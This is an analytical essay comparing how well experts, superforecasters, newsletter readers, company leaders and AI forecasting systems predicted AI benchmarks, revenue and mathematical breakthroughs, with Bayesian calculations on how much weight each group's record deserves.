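Participants' written reasons help to explain the error. Some with low forecasts thought that progress had reached the flat end of the S-curve, or that AI companies didn't care much about mathematics. One mathematician doubted that language models would ever be good at it. A participant with a high forecast looked at older benchmarks, including MATH, where scores rose from 7% in 2021 to 90% in 2024, and thought 70% to 80% on FrontierMath was plausible by 2028. This kind of base rate, which could have helped the Hypermind contestants in 2021, gave a forecast that was better than most but still too low.

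The results were similar for LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for forecasts of the best AI score on the benchmark's hardest section. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Superforecasters disagreed widely among themselves, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030.

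However, that 33% was only five problems out of 15. A reader of the institute's post noted that earlier models had together already solved three problems, though none had solved more than one. With so few problems, a model with a true success rate of 20% would solve five or more about one time in six. The question also counts the best score by any model, so each new model is another chance for a lucky result. Todd gives an even higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025. The experts clearly underestimated progress, but it is hard to say by how much.

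### Work and revenue

LEAP also asked what share of US working hours people would spend using generative AI. By Todd's account, most forecasters expected 4% at the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%, so they were again too low. But they overestimated the growth, if the figures are comparable. The survey had given them a starting point of 2% for late 2024, so they expected the share to double. A revised version of the study behind that number suggests the starting point was about 4.1%, which would mean the share rose by about 40%.

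Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Annualised revenue scales up recent revenue to a full year. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic had started 2025 at $1 billion.

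The timing of Todd's scoring makes underestimates easier to find. Revenue can pass a December forecast in July, but nobody can show that the forecast was too high until December. Todd's own forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be an overestimate. The forecasts for the end of 2025 are a fairer test because that date had passed when Todd scored them, and they missed by less.

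### Superforecasters move ahead of experts

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public 2037.

Superforecasters also expected AGI slightly earlier than experts did. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk-based occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

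These years leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen. Including it, the overall chance reaches 50% when the experts' conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. They gave 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that point at around 2057. With a range that wide, the three-year difference between the groups means little. The two-year difference on software tasks is a clearer reversal.

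The institute also repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, closing about half of the gap. Because these were the same people, a change in the panel's membership can't explain the rises.

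The superforecasters caught up with the experts but were still inaccurate. Participants also forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that AI would reach by the end of 2026. The record at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.5 hours for superforecasters, 3.4 for experts and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

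Both groups' forecasts imply that the horizon would double about every seven months. That is slower than any of METR's own trend lines, which METR finds are very similar for 50% and 80% success:

| Basis of forecast | Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 216 days | 3.4 hours |
| Median superforecaster | 209 days | 3.5 hours |
| METR trend since 2019 | 196 days | 3.7 hours |
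| METR trend since 2023 | 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| METR trend since 2024 | 89 days | 10.9 hours |

A reader who had extended any of these lines would have forecast faster progress than either group did. Even the slowest line, continued from Mythos Preview, reaches eight hours around the end of 2026, well before 2028 or 2030.

METR's staff may have done better. A comment on the prediction market *Best AI time horizon by August 2026* quotes a rough poll of them about the 50% horizon at the end of 2026. On average they gave a 68% chance that it would pass 16 hours and a 29% chance for 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues' estimate in November was up to 27 hours, between the two. At most 12 people answered the poll, and METR has changed its tasks, so this is only a hint that people who measure AI for a living forecast it better than a broad panel does.

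### The AI 2025 survey

Some of the best benchmark forecasts of the period came from newsletter readers. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, on where AI would be at the end of the year. The site had recruited them mainly through its newsletter and on X. Epoch AI helped analyse the results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
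|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | AI research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast of the AI Digest's readers was close on two benchmarks, clearly too low on two and somewhat too high on one. On FrontierMath, it can be compared directly with the forecast of LEAP's experts, who predicted 31% for the same date with about six more months of information. The AI Digest's readers started from the 24% OpenAI had reported for its model o3, while LEAP's participants saw Epoch AI's own measurement of 19%. But the AI Digest's readers also expected a larger gain, 16 points compared with 12.

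About 73% of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. They were much closer in outlook to AI safety staff than to the average AI researcher.

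In the survey, people who expected AGI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, but the difference could be chance. Following AI closely may have mattered more than believing in short timelines. The survey had no separate group of superforecasters, so it can't show that superforecasters would have done worse.

The same people did less well outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even so, revenue grew almost fivefold from the true figure, while many of them had assumed it would double or triple. Tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

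They also put the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the forecasts a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

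### A pilot study with AI forecasters as the experts

A smaller study from August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, compared 10 superforecasters with eight experts who had all forecast AI trends before. The gap between the groups was much larger than in LEAP.

METR asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely changed, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, so seeing AI do this would settle most of their disagreement about speed.

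Experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median forecast was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that AI progress had become ten times as fast. Most experts thought such an acceleration would mean AGI, which they expected to change the world quickly. Superforecasters were divided on whether it would mean AGI, and expected physical limits and human intervention to slow its effects.

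With eight experts, one person can noticeably change the median, and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, so they were not typical AI researchers. None of the questions has resolved. The closest evidence so far is the 1.9-fold speedup that METR found at Anthropic, which is less than threefold and is based on a different measure.

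### Mathematics

By 2025, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers with papers at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem of comparable importance. Their median estimate was about 2054.

LEAP's experts were more optimistic in late summer 2025, giving a median chance of 60% by 2040. Their question was easier, because it also counted AI that substantially helped a person to solve one. A quarter of them gave more than 81%, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Todd gave AI a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

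In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The published researchers' forecast was off by 28 years, one of the largest errors by any group on any AI question. They were domain experts, but knowing how AI systems worked did not enable them to predict what those systems would soon prove.

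Forecasters with excellent records were also surprised, even though they made their forecasts much closer to the event. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. The LEAP experts' 60%, spread evenly over the years to 2040, comes to about 6% a year, or 3% for half a year. The top forecasters' 5% was only a little higher, despite another year of rapid progress.

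An event forecast at 5% should happen one time in 20, so this miss alone proves little. The others make it harder to dismiss, although all the misses may come from one underlying error.

Some people predicted this kind of progress in mathematics. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But many public figures make bold predictions about AI, and somebody was likely to be right. Todd's explanation for being wrong is more useful. Todd had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to solve hard problems with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and its ability to have new ideas.

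### AI forecasters make the same mistake

The computer programs that gave the 5% forecast are not generally bad at forecasting. The systems that drew statistically level with superforecasters in July came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, which often need judgement about one-off events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. An AI system won the Metaculus Cup in September, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

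Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work in other fields keep giving forecasts that are too low for AI. Some of the specialists he consulted don't think there is anything to explain.

Larsen and others blame superforecasters' errors on ignorance of AI. But the programs can read far more about AI than any person, so if they make the same error, reading more may not be enough to correct it. However, the programs learned from human writing and may have picked up human forecasters' assumptions about how fast things change.

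### AI 2027, Todd and company leaders

The best-known inside-view forecast of the period is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes, almost month by month, how AI might automate AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Many readers thought its timeline absurdly fast. Todd considers it one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, reality would have fallen two to five months behind the scenario in the 17 months to September 2026.

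That estimate comes from the AI Futures Project itself, and it depends on which measures one includes and how one averages them. The scenario also described the single path its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. The scenario's forecasts about the Chinese government have fared worse.

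Newer evidence on the pace of *AI 2027* is mixed. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report on Anthropic as showing that the speedup of AI research is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the scenario overestimates, by a factor of more than 100, the length of real research tasks that AI can do. Overall, *AI 2027* looks accurate on benchmarks and too cautious on revenue, but its accuracy on real research work is disputed.

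Three of Todd's LEAP forecasts were within the stated range, and two were much too low. Todd had also expected the time horizon at 80% success to reach six hours by the end of 2026, nearly twice what LEAP's medians implied, and in October that forecast seemed on track. Todd says the main error was being unsure in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one, and the fast trend continued.

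The worst of Todd's misses may be partly a mistake about dates. Todd dates the 32% forecast on FrontierMath to the end of 2026 and calls it more optimistic than most. But LEAP asked about 2025, 2027 and 2030, and the median expert said 31% for 2025 and 55% for 2027, so 32% would have been optimistic only for 2025. If the forecast was for 2025, it was wrong by about 9 points rather than more than 60.

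Company leaders did surprisingly well in Todd's comparison, which finds that they were only slightly too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the AI Forecast Ledger, a small unsigned website, appears to contradict this. By September 2026 it had settled five prominent predictions about AI and judged that only one had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code.

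The two assessments are compatible, because the website counts a prediction that comes true six months late as a failure, while Todd measures how late it was. The website also picks the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Todd's measure is more useful for planning. Adding up to a year to a company leader's date would have predicted the past 18 months better than most expert medians did, though the same rule might fail badly if progress slowed.

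Even the companies could be too cautious in forecasting their own revenue. Palazzolo and Efrati write in *It's Time to Take Anthropic and OpenAI's Wild Revenue Projections Seriously* that Anthropic's projections for 2025 had sounded crazy when it made them. Its base case was about $2 billion in revenue for the year, but its annualised revenue had passed $4 billion partway through.

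## How far the record should shift weight to experts

Noah Birnbaum wanted someone to calculate how much weight superforecasters' errors on AI should shift to experts. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends on how much independent evidence the record contains, which is hard to judge. Depending on that judgment, a reader who starts with 20% of their weight on the experts could end up with anything from 41% to 94%.

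### Bayes' rule for two sources

Let E be the hypothesis that the experts' probabilities are right for a certain class of question, S the same hypothesis about the superforecasters, and D the results. Bayes' rule in odds form is:

P(E | D) / P(S | D) = [P(E) / P(S)] × [P(D | E) / P(D | S)]

The new odds, on the left, equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio.

If E is true, the experts are right in the sense that events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and someone who has heard their number would learn nothing more from the superforecasters'. The experts can be right in this sense and still give a low probability to something that happens. It is also possible that neither group is right, in which case the formula only measures which of the two is doing better.

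How far to shift also depends on which questions a reader counts. Superforecasters and domain experts were nearly equal in accuracy across all 38 resolved XPT questions, so a reader who counts them all has almost no reason to shift weight to the experts. The calculation below uses only the questions about AI progress, which is a natural choice for a reader interested in AI, but it relies on four results instead of 38.

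*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, traces this way of using forecasts to Morris, who proposed in the 1970s that a decision maker treat other people's probabilities as data and update on them with Bayes' rule. The decision maker needs a prior and a likelihood, which describes how probable those forecasts would be under each possible outcome. The likelihood is harder to specify, because forecasters often share data, methods and training. Winkler (1981) handled this by modelling their errors as correlated and normally distributed. Comparing two groups' past records is simpler than merging their forecasts, but correlation complicates that too.

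### The four XPT results

The experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. In the percentages that the Forecasting Research Institute published, the experts' probability was about 2.3 times the superforecasters' for the MATH score, 3.5 times for MMLU, 2.2 times for QuALITY and 3.7 times for the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If the four results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65. Someone who started with 80% of the weight on the superforecasters would then raise the odds in favor of the experts from 0.25 to about 16, which puts 94% of the weight on the experts.

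The figure of 65 is probably too high even before we consider dependence. The three benchmark percentages seem to cover every score at least as high as the real one, but we should compare how much probability each group put on scores very close to it. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, the three benchmark ratios would fall to about 1.8, 2.3 and 1.4. All four ratios would then multiply to about 21, and the experts would end up with 84%.

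### How much evidence four results contain

MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, and language models also won the Olympiad gold, so their unexpectedly fast improvement raised all four results. The largest errors in the Hypermind contest were also on the two benchmarks for language models.

The XPT forecasters gave a probability for each of the four results, but not for all four together. We have to make an assumption about that joint probability, and the likelihood ratio depends heavily on what we assume.

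Suppose language models could improve either fast or slowly, and each of the four results has a 60% chance if they improve fast and a 5% chance if they improve slowly. A forecaster who gives each result 25%, close to the experts' average, must then put the chance of fast improvement at 36%. One who gives each result 10%, close to the superforecasters' average, must put it at 9%. The first forecaster therefore gives all four results together a probability of 4.7%, and the second gives them 1.2%, so the results favor the first forecaster by a factor of about 4. Treating the results as independent would wrongly put that factor at 39, or 2.5 for each result. The correct factor is much smaller because once a couple of results have shown that improvement is fast, the others add very little evidence about which forecaster to trust.

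*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) models n equally good experts whose errors all have the same correlation, ρ. Together they are as informative as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent experts. The same formula is a rough guide for questions. Four questions with a correlation of one third are worth two independent ones, and four with a correlation of 1 are worth only one. At a correlation of 0.5, even 100 benchmarks would be worth slightly less than two independent ones.

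The table starts with 20% of the weight on the experts and uses 2.8, the geometric mean of the four ratios, for each independent result. The last column applies the new weights to the two groups' forecasts on the Bostrom question, 1% and 9%.

| Independent results the four are worth | Likelihood ratio | Weight on experts | Blended forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1 | 20% | 2.6% |
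| One | 2.8 | 41% | 4.3% |
| Two | 8.0 | 67% | 6.3% |
| Four | 65 | 94% | 8.5% |

Counting these as between one and two independent results seems most reasonable. The Olympiad result has the strongest case for being counted separately, because it came later than the MATH and MMLU results and required written proofs. A reader who starts with 80% of the weight on the superforecasters should therefore end up weighting the two groups roughly equally, perhaps with somewhat more on the experts. The starting point also matters. With two independent results, a reader who began with 95% on the superforecasters would move to only 30% on the experts, while one who began with 50% would move to 89%.

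Four results are few. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) studies how many past outcomes are needed to learn a nearly optimal rule for combining experts' forecasts. If the experts' information can be correlated in any way, the number of outcomes needed grows exponentially with the number of experts. If their information is independent once the outcome is known, getting within 0.1 of the best rule takes on the order of 10 to 100 outcomes, ignoring constants. Shifting weight between two groups is much easier than learning a whole rule, but four correlated outcomes still can't support a precise answer.

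More benchmarks wouldn't help much if they all measured the same thing. Sempere describes a proposal to forecast a vague idea, such as AGI, with several overlapping questions, which together capture it better than any single one. But that overlap is a drawback for learning whom to trust, and a mix of questions about chips, revenue, regulation and robotics would reveal more.

### What the new weights do to a forecast

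The difference between one result and two is enough to change a decision. The $1 million precaution against AGI, which breaks even at 5%, is worth buying at the 6.3% forecast that two results give, but not at the 4.3% that one gives. A blended forecast of 5% requires equal weights on the two groups, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 4, the same ratio as in the example with fast and slow improvement.

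The forecasts move by more percentage points for later dates. Hadshar reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 46%. The blended forecast rises from about 26% to 31% if the four results count as one result, and to 38% if they count as two.

The choice of experts can matter more than the size of the update. If we replace the five domain experts' 9% with the 3% median of all the experts who answered, even the largest update gives a forecast of 2.9% for 2030. The five domain experts are the better match for the benchmark results, which also came from domain experts, but they may not be the same people. Giving experts more weight because of those results also assumes that accuracy on benchmarks makes a group's forecast of AGI more reliable.

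### Why the update does not stop at the experts

If we treat the four results as independent, an optimist who had given each a 60% chance would have given all four together a 13% chance, while the experts gave them 0.2%. The optimist would beat the experts by a factor of about 65, just as the experts beat the superforecasters.

Suppose a reader began with 75% of their weight on the superforecasters, 20% on the experts and 5% on the optimist. The optimist's share would grow to 23% if the four results counted as one independent result, 58% if they counted as two, and 94% if they counted as four. A reader who shifts weight from the superforecasters to the experts because of these results should, for the same reason, shift some weight to people who expected even more than the experts did.

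Someone who gave every event a 100% chance would have done best. When all the surprises are in the same direction, we can't distinguish a well-calibrated optimist from someone who believes every claim about AI without also looking at predicted events that didn't happen. If the optimist gives an event 60%, the experts give it 20% and it doesn't happen, the evidence favors the experts by a factor of 2 (0.8 / 0.4). Six independent events like this would almost cancel the optimist's lead, but the XPT's four AI results don't include any.

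Todd found that company leaders' predictions were mostly a little too optimistic, so they provide some of the missing failures. The most accurate forecasts for the past 18 months would therefore have fallen between theirs and the experts'. One period of fast progress favours anyone who tends to expect it, so this isn't enough reason to give company leaders most of the weight. But a combined forecast should be able to exceed the experts' number, which no blend of 1% and 9% can do. Giving a tenth of the weight to Samotsvety's 31%, for example, would raise a blended forecast of 6.3% to 8.8%, though Samotsvety defined AGI differently.

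### Picking out the winners

Birnbaum thought the evidence favoured a few people: Larsen, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy. People mention them largely because their forecasts turned out well. Choosing forecasters for their good results also selects for good luck, which we shouldn't expect to last.

The standard correction is to shrink the observed score towards the average:

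expected skill = reliability × observed score

Both the skill and the score are in standard deviations above the average forecaster. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences in skill, from 0 (all luck) to 1 (all skill).

If 50 forecasters are equally skilled, the top scorer will still land about 2.25 standard deviations above average, which looks like roughly the top 1%. But their scores differ only by luck, so reliability is 0 and the top scorer's expected skill is average.

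Real forecasters do differ in skill. If we use the Good Judgment Project's year-to-year correlation of 0.65 as the reliability, a score of 2.25 implies an expected skill of about 1.5, still around the 93rd percentile. But the project scored its volunteers on far more than four questions. If the 0.65 reflects 100 questions a year, the usual formula for test length gives a four-question record a reliability of only 0.07. The best of 50 forecasters on four questions would then have an expected skill of 0.16, or about the 56th percentile.

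The people on Birnbaum's list have longer records than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reports that Wildeford came first out of 2,975 participants in a forecasting contest and regularly finishes in the top 20 or so. The repeated high finishes are much better evidence of skill than the win, since somebody had to come first. In a field of that size, an average forecaster would reach the top 20 about once in 150 contests, and the chance of doing so in two given years is about 1 in 22,000. But this record shows that Wildeford is an excellent general forecaster, and general forecasting skill is also the reason for trusting superforecasters.

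Kokotajlo's reputation comes from predictions about AI itself. In 2021, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that most of its technical claims held up. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to act as agents. He also predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. So many specific claims would be hard to get right by luck, and because he wrote them down in advance, nobody could pick out the successful ones afterwards.

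These successes are not all independent, though. Nardo thinks that people with good records on AI capabilities mostly got them by believing straight-line extrapolations on logarithmic graphs, even when the results sounded like science fiction. If so, many of their correct forecasts depended on the same assumption, that the lines would continue. Agreement among forecasters who share that assumption is also weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones. By the formula above, five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7 independent forecasters.

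People also praise forecasters when general opinion later moves towards them, but this can reward overconfidence. Suppose the consensus gives 20 events a 90% chance each, and 18 of them happen. A forecaster who said 99% every time would see opinion move towards them on 18 of the 20, yet their Brier score would be 0.098, worse than the consensus's 0.090.

We also don't know how many people published detailed AI forecasts in 2021 and were forgotten because they were wrong. A reader can avoid this problem by naming the promising forecasters now and scoring only their predictions from then on. In the meantime, their past results justify giving them more weight than an unknown expert, but less than their raw records suggest.

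### One lasting surprise or a faulty method?

How much weight to shift to experts also depends on why forecasts of AI have repeatedly been too low. Forecasting methods that work in other fields may be failing on AI, but some of the specialists Alexander consulted in 2026 think there is no problem to explain.

In their defense, one large surprise that lasts for years can cause a sound method to produce many errors in the same direction. In Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, for example, underestimating how fast algorithms would improve pushed all the dates back. Counting each of those dates as a separate failure would be unfair.

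Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is closer to the other side. Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report on Anthropic, and Zvi thinks much of that shift was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their own work was going.

The argument about one lasting surprise works well for forecasts made at the same time, such as the four in the XPT, but less well for forecasts made one after another. A well-calibrated forecaster who has just been too low will raise the next forecast until the result seems equally likely to fall above or below it. The chance of being too low four times in a row is then 1 in 16, however long the original surprise lasts.

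There have been roughly four such rounds: the Hypermind contest in 2021, the XPT in 2022, and LEAP's surveys in 2025 and 2026. If a faulty method gives forecasts that are too low 80% of the time, and a sound method does so 50% of the time, then four low rounds in a row have a 41% chance with the faulty method, 6.6 times the chance with the sound one. A reader who had thought it 20% likely that the method was faulty would now put that at about 62%.

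That number is only a rough guide, because the rounds involved different people, some of the forecasts covered overlapping periods, and a few were too high. There is also a selection effect, as there is with successful forecasters. If forecasters used sound methods on 16 fields for four rounds each, we would expect them to underestimate one of the fields in all four rounds, and people would write about that one.

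Still, the first surprise alone can't easily explain the most recent round. By spring 2026, LEAP's participants could see years of underestimates, yet both groups' forecasts of AI's time horizon implied slower growth than even METR's slowest trend. They may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but the habit Todd describes, of splitting the difference between fast and slow trends, would produce the same error. A fault in the forecasters' method seems more likely than not.

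If a single surprise caused the errors, forecasters have probably adjusted for it by now, and a reader can use their current forecasts as they are. If their method is faulty, the reader should expect somewhat faster progress than they forecast. How much faster is uncertain, and Zvi warns that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

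Moving weight from superforecasters to experts would not correct an error that both groups share. Such a shift made a large difference in 2022, when the two groups' forecasts were far apart. In LEAP's 2026 survey, experts expected AGI slightly later than superforecasters did, so giving experts more weight would now make the forecast later.

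## Whether success on benchmarks carries over to other questions

In the XPT, domain experts did better than superforecasters at predicting AI progress on three language benchmarks and a mathematics contest. Most people who wonder whom to trust on AI have other questions, such as whether it will take their job, how governments will respond or whether it could kill everyone. In the exchange with Larsen, Birnbaum wanted to know what class of questions people had been right about, and whether it included the claims in dispute, before giving them more weight for having been right about AI.

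Deciding which past questions should count towards a forecaster's record on a new one is a reference class problem. Deciding which past events should supply the base rate for what AI will do is also called a reference class problem, but it is a separate one. A reader could decide that only AI questions count towards a forecaster's record and still not know whether to compare AI with electricity or with the arrival of humans in mammoth territory.

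### Climate technology in the XPT

The XPT's climate questions offer a useful check, because they put specialists and superforecasters side by side on a different technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these median forecasts for 2024:

| | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
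| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters and experts both expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters.

On all six outcomes, four in AI and two in climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, which moved fast, and less accurate on climate technology, which moved slowly. We would see the same pattern if specialists were simply optimistic about technology in their own field, and that optimism happened to make their forecasts more accurate in AI.

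We can roughly calculate how much the climate results favour optimism over better knowledge as the explanation for the experts' success on AI. Suppose that experts with better knowledge would differ from superforecasters in the right direction 70% of the time in any field, and that merely optimistic experts would expect faster progress than superforecasters 80% of the time, regardless of the outcome. Outcomes within a field are related, so we count AI as one observation and climate technology as another. If the experts had better knowledge, the probability of being right on AI and wrong on climate would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 21%. If they were merely optimistic, the probability of expecting faster progress in both fields would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The evidence therefore favours optimism by a factor of about three.

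The 70% and 80% are only illustrative, and there are other reasons for caution. The institute picked out the climate results because they were surprising, and the optimism hypothesis was proposed after the results it is meant to explain. The XPT recruited its climate experts for their knowledge of a threat, so hydrogen may not count as their own technology. Some AI experts have also been far too pessimistic, such as the published researchers who expected AI's mathematical breakthroughs decades later than they happened. Optimism probably explains part of the experts' lead on AI in 2022, but optimism isn't a general rule among specialists.

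### AI outside the benchmarks

Even within AI, forecasters have not underestimated everything. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019 and later checked the crowd's forecasts on the 69 that had resolved by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). It looked at where each true answer fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, a tenth of the answers should have fallen in each tenth of the distribution.

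Taken together, the 69 answers fitted that pattern, but only because errors in opposite directions balanced out. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. On economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, it expected slightly too much, though that could be chance. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was often far off, with the true answer more likely to be below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

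These results are consistent with AI doing well on tests and having less effect elsewhere, but some of the measures were poor. The computing questions included the world's fastest supercomputers, most of which run scientific simulations. The number of papers in a six-month period depends on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also closed before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out or very soon afterwards. Even so, raising every AI forecast in the study by the same amount would have made many of them worse.

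The study doesn't compare experts with superforecasters. An earlier set of Metaculus questions, from 2019 and 2020, went to a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts. This group averaged 1.77 on questions with numerical answers, compared with 0.70 in the later tournament. Spreading probability evenly over the possible range would score zero. The group also showed no bias in either direction. These results are mildly encouraging for combining the two kinds of knowledge, but the two sets had different questions, and only 11 numerical questions in the earlier set had resolved.

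Nardo finds a similar divide in Kokotajlo's forecasts. His technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly came true, but the surge in AI propaganda was smaller than he had feared, and the split he predicted of the internet into separate ideological networks did not happen. He has also said he was probably just wrong to predict that AI would shift people's political opinions. *AI 2027* had China bringing its AI companies and computing power under central control by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

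Nardo concludes that track records in predicting AI capabilities will be less useful from now on, because politics, economics and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out. Nobody can extend a trend line to predict whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whom voters will blame if they lose their jobs to it. As further evidence, Nardo points out that *AI 2027* was less precise than the 2021 essay, although a team spent months on it and looked only two years ahead instead of five. The lower precision could also mean that Kokotajlo has become better at admitting uncertainty.

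The line between technical and political predictions is less clear than Nardo suggests. Nardo's list of mostly technical successes includes the predictions that AI would earn enough by 2023 to pay back training runs costing over $100 million, and that companies would control what chatbots say about their feelings. Kokotajlo seems to have predicted outcomes well when they follow closely from what AI can do, including some commercial ones, and badly when they depend on how societies respond to it. Superforecasters might have beaten him on the political questions just by expecting little to change, but nobody ran that comparison.

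One of the best-known failed forecasts about AI went wrong at the same step. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Hinton went from a claim about technology, that software would read scans better than people, to a claim about work, that hospitals would no longer need radiologists. The second claim doesn't follow, because radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital that relies on software has to decide who is responsible for the software's mistakes. Few people knew more about neural networks than Hinton, but that knowledge didn't extend to how hospitals run. This is only one forecast, though, and people remember it because it failed.

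Forecasters underestimated AI revenue as well as benchmark scores. This is the best evidence that their underestimates were not confined to tests, because revenue depends on what customers will pay for. Birnbaum, who thought benchmarks had little bearing on AI risk, considered revenue a stronger point.

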